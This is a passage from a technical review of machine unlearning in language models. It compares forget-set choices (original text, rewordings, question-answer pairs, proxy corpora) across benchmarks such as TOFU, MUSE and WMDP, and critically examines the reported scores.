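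These are the preprint's scores for gradient ascent on models that learned each fact from a single text:

| Model and training format | Training text: exact / one new / three new | Unseen wording: exact / one new / three new |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, sentences | 0.66 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Llama3-8B, sentences | 0.63 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B, sentences | 0.60 / 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.61 |
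| Llama2-7B, question-answer pairs | 0.90 / 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.59 / 0.59 |

In both Llama models trained on sentences, unlearning with the original text worked better against that exact text, while unlearning with a single reworded sentence worked better against other phrasings of the fact. The amount of data can't explain this difference, because both forget sets have the same number of examples. The set with three rewordings has three times as many, so its small additional gain may come from either the variety of wordings or the amount of data.

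The pattern has exceptions. In Gemma2-2B the new wording was better on both tests. With question-answer pairs the exact text was better on both, but that model gave unseen wordings an average probability of only 0.12 before unlearning, which leaves little to remove. The subtraction method that Wu and colleagues also ran, called the task vector method, favoured new wordings for question-answer pairs. It also favoured three new wordings over the exact text on unseen wordings in all three sentence-trained models. (Lee and colleagues found that the same method barely changed anything in MUSE, so its success here may not carry over to long documents.)

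These results suggest that Ellinghaus, who is concerned about the fact, should use a newly written sentence about Esbjerg in the forget set, while the publisher should use one copied from the magazine.

In the final version, published at ICLR 2026, Wu and colleagues drop the exact text and unlearn with new wordings only. They study instead how the form in which the model learned the facts affects their removal. Each cell below gives the trade-off scores for gradient ascent with one new wording and then with three, both tested on unseen wordings.

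| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Three wordings of the target facts only | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Three wordings of the retained facts only | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
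| Mixed paragraphs, scattered facts removed | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Mixed paragraphs, whole people removed | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, scattered facts removed | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

Training a model on several wordings of the target facts helps later unlearning only if the retained facts also appeared in several wordings. When only the target facts appeared in three wordings, all three models did worse at unlearning than when each fact appeared in one sentence. Harry Potter may be such a case, because many reviews, summaries and forum posts restate the plot, while much of what a developer wants to keep appears far less often.

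The scores can also understate how much unlearning damages the knowledge a model should keep. Wu and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on one sentence per fact and measured the retained facts once the average probability of the target facts had fallen to 0.10. With gradient ascent and one new wording, the average probability of the retained facts fell from roughly 0.47 to 0.16. A trade-off score of 0.62 is thus compatible with losing about two thirds of the knowledge the model should have kept.

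### Removing one fact from a mixed paragraph

Real documents usually state several facts together. A typical paragraph in Wu and colleagues' data states that Richard Perry was born in Maryland in 1956, works as an airline pilot, is married to Parker Ross and has four named children. Wu and colleagues chose 100 of the 862 facts at random for removal, so on average about one in nine facts in such a paragraph was a target.

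Gradient ascent then scored between 0.45 and 0.54 in the three models, so it removed target facts only slightly faster than the others. The forget set contained no retained facts, since it consisted of newly written sentences that each stated only the target fact. Training on paragraphs did not produce unusually strong memories either. In the preprint, Llama2-7B gave unseen wordings an average probability of 0.46 after training on paragraphs and 0.47 after training on single sentences.

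The difficulty therefore seems to come from how the model stored the facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shared wording of a paragraph makes the model learn its facts together, citing Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model trained on varied biographies can store everything about a person at that person's name. The gradients for the facts about Perry's children and his job would then overlap heavily, so each step that damages the first fact would also damage the second. Even a clean sentence about the children has to use the name "Richard Perry", where the model may also store his job. Wu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism for future work.

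Two further experiments fit the explanation. Scores rose when Wu and colleagues removed every fact about ten people, so that no paragraph about those people contained facts the model was supposed to keep. Scores also rose when the training paragraphs gave each fact its own sentence, as in "Parker Ross is the wife of Richard Perry." But those training sentences also resemble the single-fact sentences used for unlearning and testing, so a closer match in form could account for part of the second improvement.

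Adding a retain term did not solve the problem. With gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retained facts, Llama2-7B scored 0.56 on the mixed paragraphs with one new wording and 0.52 with three. The corresponding scores were 0.47 and 0.48 on question-answer pairs that combined up to 20 facts about an author. For whole authors, they reached 0.65 and 0.73.

Wu and colleagues recommend putting facts that someone might later want removed in separate sentences or paragraphs before training. This is sensible for a company preparing its own customer records, but it doesn't help Ellinghaus once a model has been trained on a profile that mixes her home town, research and childhood. It is also hard to predict which facts people will object to. Wu and colleagues point out that some celebrities may want a model to forget their families, while others are happy for it to remember them.

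### When to use the original text

The simplest argument for using original documents as the forget set is that a deletion request often names one. Wu and colleagues note in their preprint that unlearning the exact records matches the GDPR's original purpose of removing the influence of specific data. A publisher can ask for an article to be removed without anyone having to decide which facts it contains. MUSE shows that unlearning with the original text can also remove word-for-word recall almost completely.

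Less obviously, original text did well when the request covered everything about a person. The preprint compares the exact training paragraphs with newly written single-fact sentences for removing all facts about 12 people, again testing on unseen wordings:

| Model | GA: exact paragraphs | GA: one new sentence per fact | Task vector: exact paragraphs | Task vector: one new sentence per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
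| Llama2-7B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The original paragraphs worked best as the forget set in every comparison, including against rewordings of the same facts. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of text, since each person had three versions of the paragraph, but three new sentences per fact did no better than 0.59. So new wordings, which worked better when the model was trained on single sentences, do not work better for whole records that it learned as paragraphs.

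The argument against using the original text is strongest when only part of a document must be removed, because most of the loss then falls on material that nobody asked to remove. Even when the request covers the whole document, unlearning it can damage neighbouring material, as the utility scores in MUSE show. Replacing the document with clean sentences does not reliably solve this. In the preprint, when the targets were facts scattered through mixed paragraphs, gradient ascent did slightly worse with the new sentences than with the exact paragraphs, and neither removed the targets selectively.

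Availability is a separate obstacle. Even someone who has the original document may not have every text that taught the model its contents, because other texts may state the same facts. Even in MUSE, the target model for the novels was also trained on the fan wiki, which stays in the retain set. Llama 2 could likewise have learned the plot from encyclopedias and reviews, so Eldan and Russinovich had the complete novels but not every text that might have taught the model the plot.

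## What is forgotten when the forget set is question-answer pairs?

In TOFU, the model could have learned the facts only from the question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance because, in a first attempt without them, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and put words like "shadows" and "whispers" in most of their book titles. A model might guess such details without having learned anything about the authors.

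They then trained Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, on all 4,000 pairs, computing the loss only on the answers. Llama's ROUGE-L score on the questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98. As in MUSE, wrong answers earn partial credit for shared words. For unlearning, they used the same answer-only loss on the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and in the main test they asked the same questions again.

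Using one format throughout can make unlearning look more successful than it is. A lower score may mean the model has lost the fact, or only that it no longer gives a particular answer to a particular question. Maini and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and warn of "a false promise of unlearning".

### Forget quality and model utility

TOFU's main measure guards against part of this problem by rewording the answers, though not the questions. One training answer is that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The test measures the probability of a reworded version, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and of five wrong answers built the same way, such as one that names Romance. The truth ratio compares them:

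$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the reworded right answer, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the model gives the right answer a length-corrected probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.2. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give all of them 0.1, for a ratio of 1.

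Maini and colleagues compare the distribution of ratios across all the forget questions instead of requiring a particular ratio, because some questions are easier to guess than others. They collect the ratios from the unlearned model and the retrained reference, then apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A value above 0.05 means that the two distributions don't differ significantly at the usual threshold.

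Forget quality is hard to compare across forget sets of different sizes, because the same degree of forgetting could pass on a small set and fail on a large one. By the paper's formula, the two distributions can differ by up to 0.30 and still pass with 40 questions (2 authors), but only by up to 0.10 with 400 questions (20 authors).

Maini and colleagues calculate model utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores. These are the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE-L score and a version of the truth ratio, each measured on the other invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

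### The first TOFU results

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent (GA) alone, GA with each of the two retain terms that MUSE later used, and refusal tuning. On the smallest forget set, none of these methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, and none got above 0.01 on Llama. They also tried doubling the number of passes over the forget set on Phi, but it didn't help.

On the larger forget sets, some runs reached a high forget quality, but the models were then close to useless. One unlearned Llama, asked about Raven Marais's literary plans, began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running". A model that outputs gibberish can still get a high forget quality. It may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. A forget quality score from TOFU therefore means little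 without the utility score.

Unlearning did the most damage to the knowledge most similar to the forget set. When GA with retain training was used to remove 10 authors, scores dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and barely at all on general facts. The training schedule may have contributed. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) points out that TOFU draws only one retained pair for each forget pair. With 400 forget pairs and five passes, the model is trained on at most 2,000 of the 3,600 pairs it is supposed to keep. In the paper's own experiments on 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, this one-to-one sampling worked poorly.

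### TOFU facts in other formats

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, kept TOFU's training and unlearning as they were and changed only the test. They rewrote the facts as:

- multiple-choice questions
- fill-in-the-blank items, which give the start of the training answer and ask for the end
- analogies, which show how a detail relates to some of the retained authors and ask for the matching detail about another author
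- odd-one-out questions, which mix one statement about a forgotten author with statements about retained ones, or the reverse.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B after unlearning 10 authors. For each method, it uses the checkpoint whose score on the original questions was closest to the model's score before it learned the facts. All figures are percentages. The fill-in-the-blank row gives the average per-token probability of the correct ending.

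| Test | Before learning | After learning | GA | GA, retain matching | GA, retain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 40.3 | 92.6 | 29.2 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| Original questions, retained authors | 39.7 | 93.8 | 38.7 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 59.0 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Multiple choice, two options | 72.0 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
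| Analogy | 37.0 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Odd one out | 22.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |

The gap is clearest on fill-in-the-blank tests. GA with retain training returned the score on the original questions to its starting level, but the correct endings kept about four fifths of the probability they had gained from learning. When retain matching replaced retain training, they kept all of it. In Phi, they kept between a fifth and a little over half at the equivalent checkpoints.

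A possible reason is that these items supply the beginning of the answer. One unlearned Llama model kept repeating the word "love" when asked where the invented geologist Hina Ameen had studied. Given the training answer up to "Ph.D. in Geology at", it correctly continued with the University of Cambridge. Unlearning had apparently disrupted the start of the answer but not the end, although Cambridge is also an easy guess. The opposite happened with her birthplace. The model correctly answered Karachi to the open question but filled in the blank with "the historical city of Lah", presumably Lahore.

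Scores on the other formats are much weaker evidence of forgetting. Llama scored 59% on the four-option questions before it had seen the facts, far above the 25% expected from guessing. One question offers Tokyo, Rome, Sydney and Karachi as Ameen's birthplace, and her name alone suggests the answer. Learning the facts raised Llama's score by only 6 points, or 12 of the 200 questions, so unlearning had little to remove. Phi's score fell slightly when it learned the facts. On the odd-one-out questions, Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing at every stage, and Phi never scored above 27.5%.

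Joshi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is less effective than results in the original format suggest. The fill-in-the-blank results support this conclusion, but by these checkpoints the models had lost most of their ability to answer questions about the retained authors. After six more steps of GA with retain training, Llama also did badly when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer. Its score on that reading test fell from 57 to 17 for the forgotten authors and from 57 to 26 for the retained ones. Much of the drop on the original questions may therefore reflect a damaged general ability to answer questions.

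### Turning a page into pairs

Question-answer pairs about real people have to be created. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) chose 20 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia, had GPT-4o turn each paragraph of their pages into as many pairs as possible, and then removed pairs that repeated the same information. They considered using whole pages, but found that pairs work more smoothly with chat models and better resemble how people use those models.

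The process produced about 647 question-answer pairs per person, an average that seems to include the 144 related people whose pages supplied the retain set. The 20 targets alone have 15,651 pairs, or about 783 each, compared with 20 for each TOFU author.

Even several hundred pairs can miss some facts. GPT-4o worked on one paragraph at a time, so a fact that requires combining two paragraphs may never get a question. Suppose one paragraph says Marta Ellinghaus went to the school beside the ferry terminal, and another says the terminal is in Esbjerg. Neither paragraph alone leads to the question of which town she went to school in. Converting the text into question-answer pairs also drops the wording the publisher wants gone, and the pairs can't include anything the model learned from a source other than Wikipedia.

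The main score, which Choi and colleagues call "forget quality", doesn't reveal such gaps. It differs from TOFU's measure of the same name because they have no retrained model to compare against. It averages the probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio scores on the forget pairs, so a fact for which GPT-4o wrote no question can't lower the score, however well the model retains it.

### Unlearning scientific claims

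A more recent experiment tests whether forgetting one question about a fact extends to another question about the same fact. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wanted to remove claims that later research had overturned. Their forget set does not contain the papers. They had GPT-5 extract claims from each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and turn each claim into eight question-answer pairs, two of each type:

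- multiple choice
- true or false
- fill in the blank, with two possible endings supplied
- assertion and reason, where the model says whether each of two statements is true and whether the second explains the first.

The pairs were divided into two sets that cover the same claims with different questions. One set was unlearned, and the model was then tested on both. The papers came from Dolma, an open collection of training text, and the main target model was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose model family was trained on Dolma. Unlike TOFU's facts, these claims come from the model's original training.

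The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on 170 computer science claims after unlearning the first set. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version. All three methods include ordinary training on retained pairs.

| Method | Questions | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Assertion and reason | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
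| GA | Seen | 15.2 | 67.3 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| GA | Unseen | 6.5 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 17.6 | 11.4 |
| NPO | Seen | 5.1 | 34.7 | 19.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| NPO | Unseen | 3.6 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| SimNPO | Seen | 9.4 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 45.3 | 30.0 |
| SimNPO | Unseen | 5.1 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 8.8 | 10.3 |

Before unlearning, OLMo got 5.8% of the first set and 10.8% of the second set wrong. GA raised the error rate on the questions used for unlearning to 41.8% but barely changed the rate on the unseen questions. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns but do not remove the claims.

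The true/false results seem too extreme to reflect forgotten claims. A model that had forgotten the claims would have to guess, and would get about half of the questions wrong in both sets. GA produced errors on 67.3% of the seen questions and none of the unseen ones. In the sample that Paul and colleagues print, the first true/false question is true and the second is false. If the seen and unseen sets follow this pattern, unlearning mostly taught the model to avoid the word "True", which would make its answers to the unseen questions correct. Paul and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it rests on a small sample, but it fits an answer-only loss, which would act only on the word "True" and not on the words of the claim.

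Something similar may explain the damage to retained knowledge. After GA on the first set, the model was tested on other content from the same papers. It got 61.8% of the assertion-and-reason questions wrong, but none of the multiple-choice questions. It often accepted both statements but denied that one explained the other. Paul and colleagues think this suggests that unlearning weakened the relations between concepts. But in their sample, the first set's answer is that both statements are true and the reason explains the assertion, so training on the forget set may simply have penalised that phrase.

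The suppression persisted when the answer options were reordered. They put the options for 10 multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 94.6% of these versions correctly before unlearning and 47.5% after, so it had not merely learned to avoid a particular answer letter. The probability of the target answers to 50 open-ended questions about the claims also fell after GA. They report no matching figure for retained claims, so general damage could account for some of that fall.

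Llama 3 8B gave a different result in some runs. When Paul and colleagues used NPO with retain training on the first set of medical questions, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the unseen set. The effect spread to new questions, but this is weak evidence that the model forgot the claims. Someone who had never read the papers would score above 15% by guessing, since guesses on true/false questions are right about half the time. Llama's score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, also fell by 17 points.

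How often a claim appears elsewhere in the training data may also matter. The model tended to forget the answers to both sets of questions when a paper had fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that claims from well-known papers are repeated in many other training texts, so unlearning one set of questions isn't enough to remove them. They infer this from citation counts and did not count how often each claim appears in Dolma.

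### What a pair can and can't target

Question-answer pairs best suit a request like Ellinghaus's, because a one-word answer puts the whole loss on the fact. The boundary between what to forget and what to keep is also clear enough to test, because a developer can ask about her home town and her research separately. A true/false question has less of this advantage, even though it concerns the same fact.

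Bushipaka and colleagues cite earlier work which found that unlearning a question-answer pair most affects the model's answers to questions with similar syntax. For example, unlearning "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about a Renaissance historian, can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" A retain set for Ellinghaus should therefore include questions about where other people grew up, as well as questions about glaciers.

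Refusals can spread much further. Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about one person with "I don't know", and its score on the material it was supposed to keep fell from 51.2 to 3.5 out of 100. Its average on eight general benchmarks fell much less, from 64.7 to 56.0. Adding retained pairs to the training raised the retain score to 46.1, but the model forgot somewhat less of what it was meant to forget. It was important for the retain data to cover neighbouring people, because models did much worse at keeping what they should when it contained only general instructions.

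Facts that no question in the forget set covers are the hardest risk to measure, because a test built from the same list also misses them. In most of the OLMo runs, unlearning one question about a claim barely affected the model's answers to another question about that claim. There is even less reason to expect unlearning to remove a fact that no question covers. If Ellinghaus lists her home town but forgets to mention her school, the model may well keep naming the school, which would reveal the town.

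## Can domain literature stand in for unknown training data?

A list of questions can cover Ellinghaus's home town and her school, but not everything a model has learned about dangerous biology. When the training texts on a whole subject are unknown, the usual forget set is a proxy corpus of literature on that subject. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from WMDP and from later work that replaces its corpora with ones that are easier to produce.

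### How Li and colleagues built WMDP

Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the PubMed papers that experts had used to write the test questions. For the cybersecurity set, they searched GitHub using keywords about attack techniques. They had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content on attacks, and kept only those rated 9 or higher. The Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the project, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology set and 1,000 in the cybersecurity set on its *WMDP Benchmark* download page.

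Academics and technical consultants wrote the multiple-choice questions. They started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker must take, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. An early version of the test had 4,157 questions, and the version Li and colleagues published at ICML has 3,668. The test also covers chemistry, but Li and colleagues did not try to make models unlearn it because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities.

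They also collected retain sets from neighbouring fields, such as general biology papers and passages about databases and operating systems. RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, apparently because similar text retaught the model what it had just unlearned, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead.

### The original RMU result

The table shows accuracy before and after RMU in percent, except for MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10.

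| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

All the scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge barely changed. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr, leaving the biology score between 43.8 and 59.5 and cutting MMLU by 7 to 17 points. One of them, SCRUB, came from image classification. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found SCRUB performs poorly when most of the relevant training data is missing. That data usually is missing with a proxy corpus, so a method that works on original documents may fail on a proxy.

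These figures date from 2024, and later work has improved on them. Dang and colleagues found that RMU is less effective in a model's middle and later layers, and fixed this by scaling the push to the size of the activations. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU with the same forget corpora.

### How far the forgetting extends

The biology result is limited as evidence about proxies because the forget set consists of the papers behind the test questions. A low score shows that the model can no longer answer questions about those papers, but it is weaker evidence that the model has forgotten dangerous biology from other papers. Li and colleagues also suspect that many of the forget-set papers were in the models' training data, in which case the proxy would partly consist of original training documents.

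They checked whether unlearning also affected more dangerous knowledge. While writing the questions, they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests the public test is a reasonable stand-in for the private one. But the same project produced both sets of questions, and the private ones may well draw on some of the same papers.

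A lesser-known experiment in the WMDP paper avoids the problem. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of physics, law and economics from Zephyr, with freely licensed textbooks as the forget sets. They picked the books by subject, from high-school to graduate level, and cut most of the equations and exercises. The test questions came from MMLU, an existing benchmark. All figures are percentages.

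| Subject removed | Questions on it | Neighbouring subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

This is better evidence than the biology score that a model can generalise from a sample of a subject to questions written independently of that sample. It also shows how badly unlearning can damage knowledge of a related subject. Removing law erased three quarters of the model's lead over guessing in jurisprudence, though it's debatable whether anyone could remove law and keep jurisprudence.

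Accuracy also fell on subjects close to the hazardous ones. An early version of the WMDP paper reports that CUT, RMU's predecessor, lowered Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below guessing, and on computer security from 63.0% to 50.0%. Accuracy on college biology hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%). On the hazardous chemistry questions, which were not an unlearning target, it fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%. The damage was concentrated around the targets, but it included introductory material that a nursing student might need.

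Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the retain set, because Wikitext doesn't show the model where acceptable virology ends. Peleg and colleagues argue more generally that the retain set defines the effective forget set. This matters a great deal with a proxy corpus, because its papers mix hazardous material with ordinary virology.

### A textbook written by a language model

Building a forget set by hand is slow, and a developer would have to do it again for every new subject. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tried to replace the experts with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Their program needs only the name of the subject and works in three steps:

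1. GPT-4o-mini names ten subdomains.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level, which makes 800 in all.
3. It writes five textbook chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 chapters.

Zhu and colleagues then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest, although their printed samples run to several sentences each, so the pieces they used may be longer than one sentence. The samples are strikingly mild. One from the biosecurity textbook explains that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures, and another recommends consulting indigenous peoples.

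They compared the textbooks with three kinds of rival:

- The expert sets are the WMDP corpora. For cybersecurity they added CTFTime, a set of write-ups from hacking competitions that an earlier team had scraped from the web.
- The keyword sets also come from GPT-4o-mini, which named five subdomains of "biosecurity" or "cybersecurity" and then stated key facts about them, 20,000 for each subject. This process skips the audiences, bullet points and chapters.
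- The filtered sets are existing texts selected from large public collections. For biology, the main text credits the selection to GPT-4o-mini, while the appendix describes a set that the earlier team had filtered with the keyword "Biology".

The target models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with Wikitext as the retain set. Zhu and colleagues used three methods. Besides RMU, they ran representation rerouting (RR), which turns the activations on forget text away from their original direction, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to write as though it knew little about the subject. For each combination they tried a range of settings and ranked the results by a utility score:

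$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the subject to be forgotten. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). An unmodified model has a utility of 0. After RMU on the expert biology corpus, Llama3 lost 61% of its accuracy on the subject and, by the paper's figure, 4% on the general tests, so its utility was about 28. The published scores average the three best settings.

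### Four biology corpora compared

This table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where 0.25 is guessing.

| Model and method | Before | Expert | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 0.675 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.317 | 0.457 |
| Mistral, RR | 0.675 | 0.280 | 0.318 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Mistral, ELM | 0.675 | 0.323 | 0.340 | 0.306 | 0.522 |
| Llama3, RMU | 0.710 | 0.278 | 0.492 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
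| Llama3, RR | 0.710 | 0.292 | 0.377 | 0.268 | 0.672 |
| Llama3, ELM | 0.710 | 0.567 | 0.450 | 0.396 | 0.513 |

The choice of corpus made little difference to Mistral under RMU, except for the keyword set, but a very large difference to Llama3. The keyword set left Llama3's accuracy at 0.712, slightly above its starting value, and the resulting model's utility was −0.02, about the same as an untouched model's. The keyword facts might still be able to suppress biology in Llama3 at stronger settings, but the search picks the settings with the highest utility, and the stronger ones probably did so much general damage that they scored below an untouched model.

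The filtered set sometimes suppressed the target knowledge most, but it also greatly reduced general performance. Under RR, Mistral's MMLU score fell from 0.596 to 0.286 and Llama3's from 0.638 to 0.427. If the appendix is right, this corpus covers biology as a whole, so the drop in college biology, to 0.250 in Mistral and 0.294 in Llama3, is unsurprising. The results would then reflect the choice of too broad a subject as much as the effect of filtering.

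Zhu and colleagues state that their textbooks consistently outperform the automatic alternatives. By their own utility score, a textbook beat both the filtered set and the keyword set in 8 of 12 comparisons across the two subjects. One of those eight results reverses when the score is recalculated from its components, because several summary figures in the biology table don't follow from the numbers beside them. The textbooks beat the WMDP corpora in 3 of the 12 comparisons.

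The expert corpus had a clear advantage only in biology, where its average utility was 22.4 against 17.8 for the textbook. In cybersecurity, the expert corpus averaged 15.0 and the textbook 17.3, but without one very poor run for the expert corpus, the averages would have been about equal (17.6 and 16.8). The advantage in biology may arise because only the biology corpus contains the sources of the test questions, but this is a guess, since expert corpora and textbooks also differ in genre and technical depth.

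Relevance to the subject doesn't seem to explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues showed pairs of samples to two large language models and asked which sample was closer to the subject. Both usually chose the biosecurity textbook over the WMDP papers, but the papers produced higher utility in five of six comparisons.

### Expert text and the loss of arithmetic

The cybersecurity experiments show how much can go wrong with a corpus that people selected for the purpose. Here is the accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, after each model had unlearned cybersecurity:

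| Forget set | Mistral, RMU | Mistral, RR | Llama3, RMU | Llama3, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| CTFTime | 0.045 | 0.219 | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| WMDP (expert) | 0.482 | 0.037 | 0.518 | 0.737 |
| Textbook | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Filtered | 0.290 | 0.468 | 0.756 | 0.685 |
| Keyword | 0.496 | 0.477 | 0.757 | 0.757 |

Unlearning the CTFTime write-ups nearly wiped out arithmetic ability in three of the four cases. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that careful curation matters, since the earlier team had filtered the write-ups only by length or keywords. But unlearning the WMDP passages did just as much harm to Mistral under RR, although it barely affected Mistral under RMU or Llama3 under RR. Whether a corpus is safe to unlearn appears to depend on the model and the method as well as on how the corpus was compiled.

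After RMU with CTFTime, Mistral's arithmetic score fell from 0.502 to 0.045, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.597. Testing only on MMLU would have missed the damage. The retain set may have left arithmetic unprotected, because competition write-ups and code contain a lot of numbers and step-by-step working and Wikitext contains little of either. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

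### Harry Potter novels against Harry Potter textbooks

For Harry Potter, the original text is available as a forget set, so Zhu and colleagues could compare it directly with a proxy. They used excerpts from the novels, a textbook from the full three-step process and a simpler textbook for which GPT-4o-mini wrote chapters straight away. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about the books. These are the results for Llama3:

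| Method and forget set | Harry Potter | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.511 | 0.638 |
| RMU, novel excerpts | 0.368 | 0.206 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| RMU, full textbook | 0.262 | 0.733 | 0.510 | 0.611 |
| RMU, simple textbook | 0.365 | 0.744 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| RR, novel excerpts | 0.316 | 0.754 | 0.520 | 0.595 |
| RR, full textbook | 0.255 | 0.756 | 0.511 | 0.603 |
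| RR, simple textbook | 0.425 | 0.760 | 0.514 | 0.565 |

The full textbook brought the model close to random guessing with either method, and the novels did not. Under RMU, the novels also destroyed most of the model's arithmetic ability. This may be because RMU changes the model's activations on every token of the forget text, and most of a novel is ordinary English that the model also needs elsewhere, whereas a textbook about Hogwarts names characters, places and spells in nearly every sentence. The textbook format isn't enough on its own, though, because under RR the simple textbook did worse than the novels.

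Other rows of this comparison are unreliable as printed. For Mistral under RR and Llama3 under ELM, the novels and the full textbook have identical scores on every test but different utilities, so at least one row in each pair must be wrong. For Mistral under RMU, the paper reports that the novels reduce general ability by 37.9%, but the three test scores beside that figure imply a loss of about 3%. With the smaller loss, the novels' utility would be about 30 instead of 13.6, nearly level with the textbook's 31.6. The RR rows above also contain a discrepancy, though it is too small to change the order. The paper reports general gains of 0.56% for the novels and 0.58% for the full textbook, but the scores imply losses of 1.6% and 1.7%.

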